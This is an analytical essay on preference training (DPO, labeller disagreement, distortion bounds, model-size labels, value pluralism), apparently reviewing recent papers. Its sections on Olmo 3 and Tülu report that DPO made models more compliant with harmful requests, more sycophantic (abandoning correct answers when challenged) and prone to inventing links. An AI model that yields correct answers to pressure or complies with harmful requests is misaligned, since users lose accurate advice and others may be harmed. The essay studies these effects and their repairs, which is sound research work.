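Learning from labels on which people disagree could harm minorities who need something badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on university admissions and learns from its mostly well-off users. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the advice for most users but could leave others unable to afford university. The same paper notes that giving extreme preferences their full weight could also be dangerous, because a small group that passionately wants harmful answers would gain influence in the same way.

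Shirali and colleagues give a reason for comparing the result with the average: a person's choices reveal the differences between their scores but not the absolute level. Adding five points to all of one person's scores wouldn't change that person's choices, and so wouldn't change the labels, but it could change the answer picked by a rule such as "maximise the score of the least satisfied person". They prove that, under mild conditions, only averages avoid this problem, though the averages may weight people unequally. They accept that choosing the weights is a social and political decision.

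However, relying on this average assumes that a larger score difference reflects a stronger feeling. In the Bradley–Terry model, preferring an answer by ten points means choosing it with near certainty, whether because of strong feelings or careful reading. An expert who always notices a trivial error would have a large score difference, while a distracted labeller who cares deeply about the subject might have a small one. If the 40% in the example were only more consistent than the 60%, their ten points would be a poor reason to give them more influence. The impossibility result would still hold, but the average that DPO fails to maximise would not necessarily be the one we should want.

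### What more information about labellers gains

Knowing that two labels came from the same person, even on different prompts, allows a partial correction. Shirali and colleagues first train a model on such linked labels to predict how often one person would make any two given choices. From this model they estimate V, the variance of labellers' score differences on a pair. They then replace DPO's predicted share of labels, σ(h), with

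σ(h) + (α / 2) × σ″(h) × V,

where σ″ measures how sharply σ bends at h, and α sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has α = 0, and the theory recommends α = 1.

In a simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the two answers on either side of it had the highest average score. With α = 1, the corrected version already favoured those two answers. However, the correction is an approximation for fairly small disagreements. In the example with the strong minority, V is about 34.6, and putting the true average of −2.8 into the formula predicts that 88% of labels favour A, when the actual share is 52.8%.

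DPO can learn users' average preference exactly if every type of user labels every pair, but only by using the pairs on which they all agree. If two labellers prefer A to B by d₁ and d₂ points, their odds of choosing A under the Bradley–Terry model are exp(d₁) and exp(d₂). The odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are therefore exp(d₁ + d₂), which depends only on the sum of their preferences.

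Keeping only unanimous labels discards nearly all the labels for pairs on which people disagree strongly. If three members of a five-person panel prefer A by 2 points and two prefer B by 10, the same proportions as before, the panel is unanimous only about once in 590 attempts. When it is unanimous, it almost always picks B, the better answer on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, every loss function of this kind that reliably finds the best model must ignore the contested pairs.

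Shirali and colleagues also tested the consensus method on HH-RLHF conversations, which they relabelled according to the preferences of three invented types of user, who favoured long, short or medium-length text. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and measured how often its ranking of two answers matched the average preference.

| Training method | Labels from random users | Unanimous labels only |
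|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Consensus labels improved both methods by 4.3 points. The gap between DPO and the reward model was about five times as large, so something other than disagreement caused most of DPO's errors in this test. To get consensus labels, the researchers drew new simulated verdicts for each pair until all three users agreed, which would be expensive or impossible with real people.

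As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores, and using the averages to relabel the data before running DPO. This keeps the contested pairs, but the developer has to know each labeller's type. Orlikowski and colleagues' results suggest that demographic details are a poor guide to it.

### How bad can the result get?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's distortion. This is the worst-case ratio of the average benefit users would get from the best permitted model to the average benefit they get from the trained model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half the achievable benefit.

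They assume that each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness k. A person prefers an answer worth 1 to an answer worth 0 with probability σ(k). (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the β in the DPO loss.) If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

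when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited data.

If people choose the worst answer over the best one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. For example, suppose 2.3% of people get a benefit of 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the labels don't show which answer is special. Yet its average benefit is 0.023, compared with just under 0.010 for each of the others.

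Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to DPO, has the best possible guarantee on distortion. It looks for a model whose answers would not lose a vote to those of any other permitted model, instead of fitting scores. In this analysis, DPO and RLHF have the same distortion as each other, and it is worse than that of Nash learning.

| Method | If the model may move any distance from its starting point | If the model must stay close to its starting point |
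|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with k |

The exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the answers that labellers compared and those the model can give. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model hardly ever produces. The fitted scores will then be accurate for comparisons with C but may be badly wrong about A against B. Because the model has to stay close to its starting point, it can't switch to C and must use those scores to choose between A and B. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion becomes when labellers compare answers that the model would give.

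If the choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited. UltraFeedback has this weakness because of the Zephyr rule for pairing answers, and its use of answers from outside models is a second weakness. But GPT-4 labelled all the answers, so the only disagreements in the dataset are between GPT-4's own criteria or between its judgements at different times. The theorem also assumes a far more extreme imbalance than a typical dataset has. Because it describes the worst case, it gives no estimate of how much users lose in practice.

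Nash learning would fix the example with three answers but not the one with the strong minority. With three answers, it would always choose A, whether or not C was available, because A wins every vote. With the strong minority, it would also choose A, because A gets 52.8% of the votes. If each person's less preferred answer is worth 0, B's average benefit there is 4.0 and A's is 1.2, a ratio of 3.3. This is within the guarantee, about 5 for preferences this sharp, but is still a large loss.

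In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to models that know which groups a user belongs to. Their method gives every group the same worst-case guarantee at once, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. However, coffee is a matter of taste, and giving each group its own answer would not settle a dispute about what a model should tell anyone.

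### If labellers share an ordering

This objection to the shared-quality reading largely fails if labellers agree on the order of the answers. If every labeller scores A above B, each is more likely to choose A than B over any third answer. A therefore has the higher average win rate, however often each answer appears in the dataset, and both DPO and the average score rank A above B. Shirali and colleagues confirm that when everyone has the same scores, the Borda count ranks the answers in the same order as those scores.

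DPO can still underestimate how much better A is. Suppose half of the labellers prefer A by 0.2 points and the other half by 10. The average lead is 5.1 points, but about 77% of labels favour A, so DPO learns a lead of only 1.2. This kind of error makes the model favour the better answer too weakly, but it doesn't reverse the order.

Labellers' mistakes are a bigger problem for this reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual cases, fitted scores recover the right order if the errors in judging each answer are independent and follow the same distribution. But some answers are harder to judge than others. Suppose everyone would rank the answers A, B, C after careful reading, but A's main strength comes near the end, and 45% of labellers stop before reaching it and rank A last. The votes are the same as in the first example, and DPO again puts B first, although nobody's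 values differ.

De Langis and colleagues found that labellers often stop before the end of an answer, so errors of this kind are plausible. A developer who knew that 45% of labellers had missed the best part of A should correct their labels and train the model to prefer A. If the same 45% had read everything and still objected to A, the developer should not correct their labels, because that would mean overruling them on a question of values.

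## Do chosen labels change a model's values when nobody judged values?

A developer can label every answer from a stronger model as chosen and every answer from a weaker one as rejected, without checking which answer in a pair is better. This method produced about half of the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Training on the full set of pairs made the models more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests.

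### Pairs without a judge

The method rests on the idea, proposed by Geng, Ivison and colleagues in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could already write a better answer than either. They first showed this with bold headings. They used DPO to train a small Llama model, whose answers averaged 5.9 headings, on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two. After training, its answers averaged 81.1 headings. Reversing the labels instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both answers hardly changed it.

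Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, instead lowered the average number of headings to 4.4 when the examples had three. DPO trained the model to write more headings, but the preference pairs didn't indicate how many to write.

In their test of answer quality, Geng and colleagues labelled answers by the size of the model that wrote them. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model generated about 265,000 chosen answers, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version generated the rejected ones. They then used these pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, another open model, before it had any other preference training. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0. For that data, GPT-4o had scored answers from much stronger models, at a cost of about $10,000.

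GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, so it would have reversed about 52,000 labels. Yet a model trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers scored 62.9, about the same as the model trained on the size rule's labels.

These results favour the shared-quality reading. The size rule ignores how anyone weighs caution against helpfulness, or brevity against detail. If labels mostly recorded such weightings, the rule would rarely match an AI judge's verdicts, and a model would learn little from it. However, most of the benchmarks test mathematics, programming, knowledge or other tasks with right answers, where the shared-quality reading was already strongest. The main exception is AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares chat answers. The model's score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1, compared with 32.8 when it was trained on the original data.

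Geng and colleagues also proved that the method can work in a much simpler model, logistic regression. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher match an ideal model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training improves the student if

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × N,

where N measures how far the teachers' other differences reinforce the student's existing errors. When a model has many parameters and the teachers' errors point in random directions, N is usually small. For example, a student that is 80% accurate can learn from teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve it.

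Two real models from one company differ in consistent ways, though. If the larger one usually writes longer answers or gives in more easily to pressure, that difference appears throughout the dataset.

### Quality or authorship?

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well such a habit predicts the label. If the stronger model shows some feature in a share p_c of its answers and the weaker one in a share p_r, and they write independently, then guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

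½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|.

Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weaker one in 30%. Someone who always picked the answer with bullet points, and guessed at random when both or neither had them, would get 75% of the labels right. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs favour bullet points just as often. With many models, a habit unrelated to quality tends to average out.

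One experiment replaced the answers in a preference dataset built for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Ai2 model. Training on the original data, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models, raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When the answers came from a single pair of models instead, the score fell by an average of 0.14 points across the pairs tested. In one of those pairs, the larger model's answer was longer 82% of the time. For maths answers from another pair, picked as an extreme case, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate chosen from rejected answers perfectly.

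This result conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success, which they repeated on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The two studies used different teachers and benchmarks, and trained models of different sizes. Answer length may also explain part of the conflict, because Geng and colleagues' chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Training on labels assigned by model size can teach a model quality, the larger model's habits, or both.

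### Olmo's values before and after DPO

Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3's chat model, contains about 260,000 pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, break it down as follows:

| Pairs | How Ai2 made them |
|---|---|
| 125,000 | Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one |
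| 125,000 | GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models |
| 10,000 | Conversations with several turns |

Ai2 used the same idea for its reasoning models. According to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), pairing answers with even worse ones gave a useful training signal when training on the better answers alone offered little further improvement.

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, examines how each stage of training changed the values of the 7-billion-parameter chat model. The model answered tens of thousands of requests that each set two values against each other. An AI judge rated how far each answer favoured either value, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the ratings into a ranking of 265 values. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of safe behaviour, and fell during DPO.

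The researchers could also predict much of the change from DPO without training the model. For each preference pair, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the rejected answer from its activity on the chosen one. They measured how closely these differences matched a direction representing each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741.

This is less impressive than correctly forecasting 265 separate values, because most of the change came from a lower tendency to refuse, and many values move together when a model refuses less. Sun and colleagues think their method was probably detecting this simpler tendency. They also consider their prediction results across a wider range of models and datasets somewhat inconclusive. The decline in safety-related values during DPO is a measurement, so it doesn't depend on the prediction method.

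A model that starts answering harmless questions it used to refuse has improved by most people's standards. Whether Olmo became less safe therefore depends on which requests it stopped refusing.

### Goodfire's audit

Bhalla and colleagues' *Anatomy of Post-Training* partly answers this question. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. They ran preference data through a model before training and looked for concepts that were more active on chosen answers than on rejected ones. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that these differences predicted what the model learned with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect.

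Goodfire found that DPO on both Dolci and the Tülu 3 data improved general performance but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially those framed as fiction. Ai2 (2026) confirms this account for Olmo and adds that Goodfire traced part of the increase in compliance to pairs in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one did not. It is easier to see that these labels favour compliance than to work out what the labels for better-written answers, discussed earlier, reward.

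Other changes were narrower. When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more links, nearly all of them invented. It also praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although its overall score for flattery had barely changed. In another group of pairs, the chosen answers were stories in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish, while the rejected answers politely declined to write them. After training, the model wrote such stories more readily, which Goodfire counts as an unwelcome result. Many users would disagree, since the story harms nobody and refusing to write it is arguably the worse answer.

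Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait:

- Data filtering removes the pairs, or parts of answers, in which the trait explains the label.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the trait to the prompts during training. The model can then attribute the trait to the request, which the developer leaves out afterwards.
- Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, so that DPO has less reason to strengthen it.
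- Reward shaping replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the correction.

In an experiment with planted traits, Goodfire used its method to find and remove a habit of mentioning goblins, which had appeared in about half of the trained model's responses. Goodfire reports that, on the real data, targeted changes avoided the loss of safety and kept a similar gain in performance, but only partly reduced the invented links and the praise for bad physics. Goodfire is building these methods into a product, so an independent test of the repairs would be valuable.

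All four repairs also require someone to decide which traits are unwanted. The developers of a children's tutor and a tool for novelists could reasonably decide differently about violent fiction. Using any of the repairs therefore means making a value judgement that the size rule had left out.

### Did the unjudged labels cause the change?

The studies by Goodfire and by Sun and colleagues can't show whether chosen labels change a model's values when nobody judged values, because GPT-4.1 judged about half of Dolci. The pairs that reward compliance may come mainly from that half. The Tülu 3 data had a similar effect, but GPT-4o had scored the answers in all of it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found that OLMo 2 also became more willing to comply with some harmful requests after DPO, even though GPT-4o had graded the answers in its preference data.

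Geng and colleagues' safety tests allow a more direct comparison because the prompts and the starting model stayed the same. The table shows average resistance to jailbreaks on a scale where 100 is best.

| Training data | Model that wrote the chosen answers | Model that wrote the rejected answers | Tülu 3 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
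| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Original data, scored by GPT-4o | Various | Various | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |

Jailbreak resistance fell most with the data that gave the best benchmark results. Only in that set did the chosen answers come from a model that was easier to jailbreak than the one behind the rejected answers, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the trained model inherited this weakness. But resistance also fell by 8 points with the Llama pair, where the chosen answers came from the model that was harder to jailbreak. The original data lowered resistance nearly as much as the worst unjudged set. Geng and colleagues think the shared prompts may be responsible, since a model can't learn to be safer from prompts that rarely reveal a difference in safety. None of the datasets had much effect on refusals of plainly unsafe requests, which stayed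 at about 96%.

Blank and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about labels chosen without anyone judging values, though it concerns sycophancy rather than refusals. They asked models 1,000 factual questions they could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. Olmo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

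Training on only the GPT-judged half of the data produced less than half of this increase, while training on only the unjudged half raised the rate to 35%. Reversing the labels on the unjudged pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were the same with the original and reversed labels, so the direction of the labels must have caused the difference.

The result also held for Tülu 3. DPO on its original data slightly reduced sycophancy, but when the researchers kept the prompts and replaced the answers with new ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

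Yet the pairs contain almost no examples of this behaviour. Only 11 pairs in Dolci involve a user correcting a fact, and both answers in each pair do what the user asks. Where an AI judge found that only one of two answers accepted a user's false premise, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. A labeller reading those pairs would conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

The explanation lies in how DPO fits the labels. Let p_C(y) be the probability that Qwen3-32B writes answer y, and p_R(y) the probability that Qwen3-0.6B does. If we see two answers and know only that each model wrote one, the probability that y₁ is the chosen answer is

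σ(ln(p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)) − ln(p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂))).

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)) as the score. Nobody disagrees about these labels, so the problems with averaging different labellers don't arise. The score measures how much more likely the larger model is than the smaller one to give an answer, whether because the answer is correct or because it is deferential. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 datasets made with different pairs of models, the logarithm of each pair's ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

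Qwen3-0.6B's low rate may be partly due to a lack of ability. A very small model might repeat its answer because it hardly responds to the user's objection. In that case, training on the labels would partly teach models to pay attention to what the user just wrote, which is usually good but can have a bad effect when the user is wrong. The experiments also cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. This may be why Goodfire, which measured sycophancy differently, found little overall change.

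The equivalent test for refusals would be to train a model on each half of Dolci separately, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, and count how often each model refuses harmful and harmless requests.

### Does earlier safety training survive?

DPO can weaken a model's safety training without removing most of it. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models to act as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. The 144 tasks were mostly legitimate requests that carry a risk, such as freeing up disk space without deleting important files. AI judges scored safety and helpfulness separately, from 0 to 3. The models learned from safety labels first and helpfulness labels second, and the share of the safety gain that survived was

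(safety after both − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone).

For example, if the scores were 1.0 after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone and 2.26 after both, the share would be 1.26 / 1.5, or 84%. These scores are invented, but 84% is the average Plaut found.

The result is a good reason not to assume that any training for helpfulness will destroy a model's safety. But it doesn't contradict the findings on Olmo, and Plaut presents it as separate from work on chat models. Refusing a dangerous request is a different skill from checking a patient's records before changing a dose. In the second stage, DPO also penalised the models for moving away from their safety-trained versions, which would help preserve what they had learned. Olmo's DPO stage also started from a safety-trained model,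 so the penalty alone doesn't guarantee that nothing is lost.

Plaut's labels also affected a quality they didn't measure. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated across the answers used for training (R² = 0.01), but strongly and negatively related across the trained models (R² = 0.77), so models that became more helpful tended to be less safe. Training on the average of the two scores only produced another compromise between them, even though the data included answers that did well on both.

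### Can a label encode a value that nobody judged?

The unjudged half of Dolci records very little human judgement about values. Ai2 judged that Qwen3-32B is generally a better model than Qwen3-0.6B, and applied that judgement to 125,000 pairs. Nobody decided that Olmo should abandon correct answers under pressure. Some human values may still have entered indirectly, because Qwen's developers trained the larger model to behave in certain ways.

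Preference labels can carry information that reliably produces a trait even when no single label reveals it. For example, training on the original labels raised sycophancy well above its starting level, and training on reversed labels lowered it well below. Blank and colleagues deleted up to 60,000 of the pairs most closely associated with sycophancy, but it didn't fall. By contrast, Goodfire could trace part of Olmo's greater compliance to particular pairs, which anyone can read and dispute.

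A change in the model after training doesn't show that the labels favoured that change. Sun and colleagues also trained Olmo on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, where the chosen answer is usually the safer one, and the model became less safe. Many of those chosen answers are still harmful, as Chehbouni and colleagues found, and much worse than what Olmo would have written itself, so they were poor examples of safety even though the labels favoured it.

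The unjudged pairs don't fit neatly into the value-resolution reading, which assumes a labeller with priorities. If the larger model complies with a borderline request and the smaller one refuses, the compliant response is marked "chosen", just as it would be by a permissive labeller. How the conflict is settled depends on the two models' habits. The result also isn't the random error that the shared-quality reading predicts, because the same habits recur across thousands of pairs and more data strengthens their effect.

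A developer can fairly call such a shift unintended the first time it happens. But Ai2 and Goodfire have now published the pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, so anyone who trains on Dolci without changing those pairs accepts that trade-off, even if no labeller chose it.

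## Could a single label be neutral between reasonable values?

Developers who learn that their labels have shifted a model's values may want neutral labels, meaning ones that people with different but reasonable values could all accept. Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values, which can conflict and have no single correct ranking. It suggests that some pairs of responses have no neutral label. Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher most closely associated with pluralism, held that liberty and equality conflict in this way, and that no formula determines how much of one a society should give up for the other. He did not think that every choice is therefore acceptable, and a pluralist can deny that every preference expresses a genuine value.

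Applied to preference pairs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some prompts set values against each other.
2. A binary label has to rank the two answers.
3. Neither facts nor reason establish one correct ranking.
4. The label therefore takes a side between reasonable values.

In one of the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues print from MultiPref, the user asks, "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One answer says that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train a pet, which puts the animal's welfare first. The other starts to list acceptable ways, which leaves the decision to the owner.

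### How far does agreement reach?

People can accept the same label for different reasons. A Buddhist might choose the refusal out of compassion for all living things, a Christian because people are stewards of creation, and a utilitarian because pain is bad. John Rawls called this kind of agreement on political principles an overlapping consensus, and the idea carries over to labels. If such a consensus covers most prompts, the pluralist argument applies to few pairs. The MultiPref figures give this objection some support, since disagreements over safety affected only about 6% of pairs.

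The pluralist can reply that people often agree on a principle only while it stays abstract. Nearly everyone opposes cruelty to animals, but they may disagree about whether a sharp tug on a lead is cruel. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) make this point about the word "alignment" in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words that unite people because they have no fixed meaning. Everybody can support a model "aligned with human values", but once a developer writes instructions and hires labellers, somebody has to give the phrase a meaning, which involves choosing whose values to use.

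Agreement on one verdict can also hide differences that matter in other cases. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how closely language models follow an organisation's way of making decisions with how often they reach the right output. In one field, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the process were about equally accurate. Labellers could likewise choose the same label for different reasons. The Buddhist and the utilitarian agree about smacking a dog but may disagree about putting down a healthy dog that bites. A model that learns from their shared label has to extend it to such cases, and may do so in a way that one of them rejects.

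The objection therefore reduces the number of disputed pairs but doesn't eliminate them. In the pet example, the label is neutral between the Buddhist, the Christian and the utilitarian, but not between them and an owner who thinks a light smack is harmless. To call it neutral between all reasonable views, we would have to show that the owner's view is unreasonable.

### Can a labeller decline to choose?

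MultiPref's labellers could declare a tie, and Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would declare one when people's preferences are likely to diverge. In *LIVS* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images of public spaces, roughly half of the comparisons remained neutral. The paper attributes this to lasting conflicts between local needs, but people may also mark two images as equal because the images hardly differ.

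A tie still affects the trained model. Suppose the developer enters it in DPO as one label for each answer. The loss is then lowest when the lead h is 0, and from the definition of h this means

π(complying) / π(refusing) = π_ref(complying) / π_ref(refusing).

The tied pair trains the model to keep its existing behaviour, even though the labeller took no side. If the starting model refuses nine times as often as it complies, the tie trains it to keep that ratio. Leaving the pair out has a less predictable effect, because the model must still answer owners who ask about discipline, and other training data will determine what it tells them. The experiments on Olmo showed that pairs with no obvious bearing on a behaviour can change it considerably.

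Another way to avoid the choice is to change what the model produces. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of opinions the public finds acceptable, presents all reasonable views. A steerable model adopts a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

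| Form of pluralism | Response to the pet question | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the case against physical discipline and the milder methods some owners defend | Which views are reasonable |
| Steerable | Refuses or complies, depending on the perspective requested | Which perspectives to allow |
| Distributional | Refuses as often as people in the population would | Which population to copy |

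The Overton approach looks the most promising for the pet question because one answer could include both views. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may add restrictions, such as safety rules. They could survey people, group similar responses and set a minimum level of support. If 20% of people accept a light smack, the answer would include that view if the minimum were 10% but not if it were 25%.

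An answer that includes both views also doesn't treat them equally. The owner who wanted a list of methods gets one, but with an unwelcome lecture. Someone who thinks a model should never explain how to hit a dog still gets the explanation. Leaving out the methods and only mentioning that some owners use them would satisfy the objector but frustrate the owner. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism "may never be completely neutral", though they think it can be fairer than picking one view. They also warn of false balance, where a model presents a fringe opinion as equal to a well-supported one.

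Labellers must then decide how an answer with several views compares with the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tested this on prompts too vague to have one clear answer. An AI judge gave answers covering several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, and answers asking the user to clarify 6.94. Both are sensible ways to handle a vague question, and preferring one is itself a judgement. The test used unclear requests rather than moral disputes, so the judge might treat the pet question differently.

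Two refusals of the same request can express different values. In contested MultiPref pairs where both answers refused a request from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the AI judge preferred refusals that criticised the user's request or values. These won 65% of the time and lost 25%, while refusals that plainly stated that the model could not comply won 22% and lost 71%. A labeller who wants the model to refuse without lecturing the user would probably reverse some of these verdicts.

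Preference training may encourage Overton answers somewhat. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a suggestion that Overton answers fit existing practice, because longer replies typically include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to give such answers. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer assertive answers, which could teach models to state one view confidently.

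Copying a population's views creates a more serious problem for the pet question. If 20% of people would recommend smacking a dog, the model would recommend it to one owner in five, at random. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that proportional models would repeat harmful opinions, and suggest filtering out opinions that fail a test of reasonableness.

They also found that training after the pre-training stage usually moves models' answers to survey questions away from the spread of human opinion. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the distance between Gemma 7B's answers and those of Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 before this training to 0.51 after it. The comparison covers all of that training together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels.

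### Is one ranking correct?

Facts can affect the ranking even if they don't settle it. Suppose research showed that physical punishment makes dogs more aggressive and no more obedient. An owner who cared only about obedience would then have a good reason to choose the refusing answer. Some labellers who disagreed may have shared the same values but held different beliefs about what works, or they may have pictured different actions, such as a slap and a hand on the collar. More evidence or a clearer question might bring them to agree, but neither would settle how much pain would be acceptable if a method did work.

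Value monists think this last question has an answer too. They hold that there is only one basic value, such as well-being, and that other values matter only as means to it or parts of it. If that value is well-being, the better answer is the one that leads to more of it for dogs and people together. The prompt's wording helps the monists' case, because the user asks which methods are *acceptable* and the first answer can be read as replying that none are. If there are moral truths, at least one of the two answers contains a false claim, and the labellers who preferred it may have made a mistake.

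Monism doesn't make the correct ranking easy to find. A labeller would have to estimate how often owners follow the advice, how much following it hurts the dog and how much the dog's pain matters compared with the owner's convenience. Careful people could reasonably disagree about these estimates for years. A correct label could exist, but the labeller would have no agreed way to show that they had chosen it.

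Pluralists can also accept that some rankings are correct, because conflicting values don't always prevent a comparison. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. They are incomparable if no positive relation of value, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them in a given respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration or covering value. Incomparable things must be incommensurable, since a common scale would allow a comparison, but incommensurable things may still be comparable.

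In one of Chang's examples, justice and mercy have no common scale, but a state policy of proportional punishment is still better than a traffic warden's merciful decision to ignore one parking offence when we compare them by their contribution to the state's political legitimacy. Similarly, helpfulness and harmlessness may have no common unit, but refusing to explain how to build a bomb is clearly better than explaining it when we compare the two responses by their benefit to humanity.

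This suggests that a developer could ask labellers which answer is better in one stated respect, instead of scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adding the scores. For the pet question, the complying answer probably wins on "serving the user's request" and the refusing answer on "protecting those who can't protect themselves", so the result depends on which respect the developer chooses. A broader covering value such as "benefit to everyone affected" includes both, but labellers would have to weigh them again. A covering value also doesn't guarantee a winner, since two options can, in Chang's view, be "on a par", meaning comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

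*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a preferential gap, in which a person prefers neither of two options but doesn't regard them as equally good. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish such a gap from a tie. For example, if a labeller can't choose between the two pet answers, we could add a useful tip about rewarding good behaviour to the one that refuses. If the original answers were exactly equal, the labeller should now prefer the improved refusal, so if they still can't choose, there may be a gap.

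A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent a labeller who prefers the improved refusal R⁺ to the original refusal R, but has no preference between either refusal and the complying answer C. If we treat a lack of preference as equal scores, then r(R) = r(C) and r(R⁺) = r(C), so r(R⁺) = r(R). This contradicts the labeller's preference for R⁺ over R, which requires r(R⁺) > r(R).

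Scoring helpfulness and caution separately avoids the contradiction. Suppose C scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for caution, while R scores 3 and 5. The labeller considers any weight for helpfulness between 0.5 and 0.7 defensible, with the rest going to caution. C has the higher weighted score when the weight for helpfulness is above 0.6, and R does when it is below 0.6. The tip raises R's helpfulness to 3.1, which moves that threshold to about 0.61, so which response scores higher still depends on which defensible weight the labeller uses.

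| Answer | Total with a weight of 0.5 | Total with a weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| R | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| R⁺ | 4.05 | 3.67 |

R⁺ beats R under both weights, but neither version of the refusal beats C under both. So the labeller can prefer R⁺ to R but have no overall preference between either of them and C. The test would need care with real data, because a labeller who didn't notice the tip would give the same responses.

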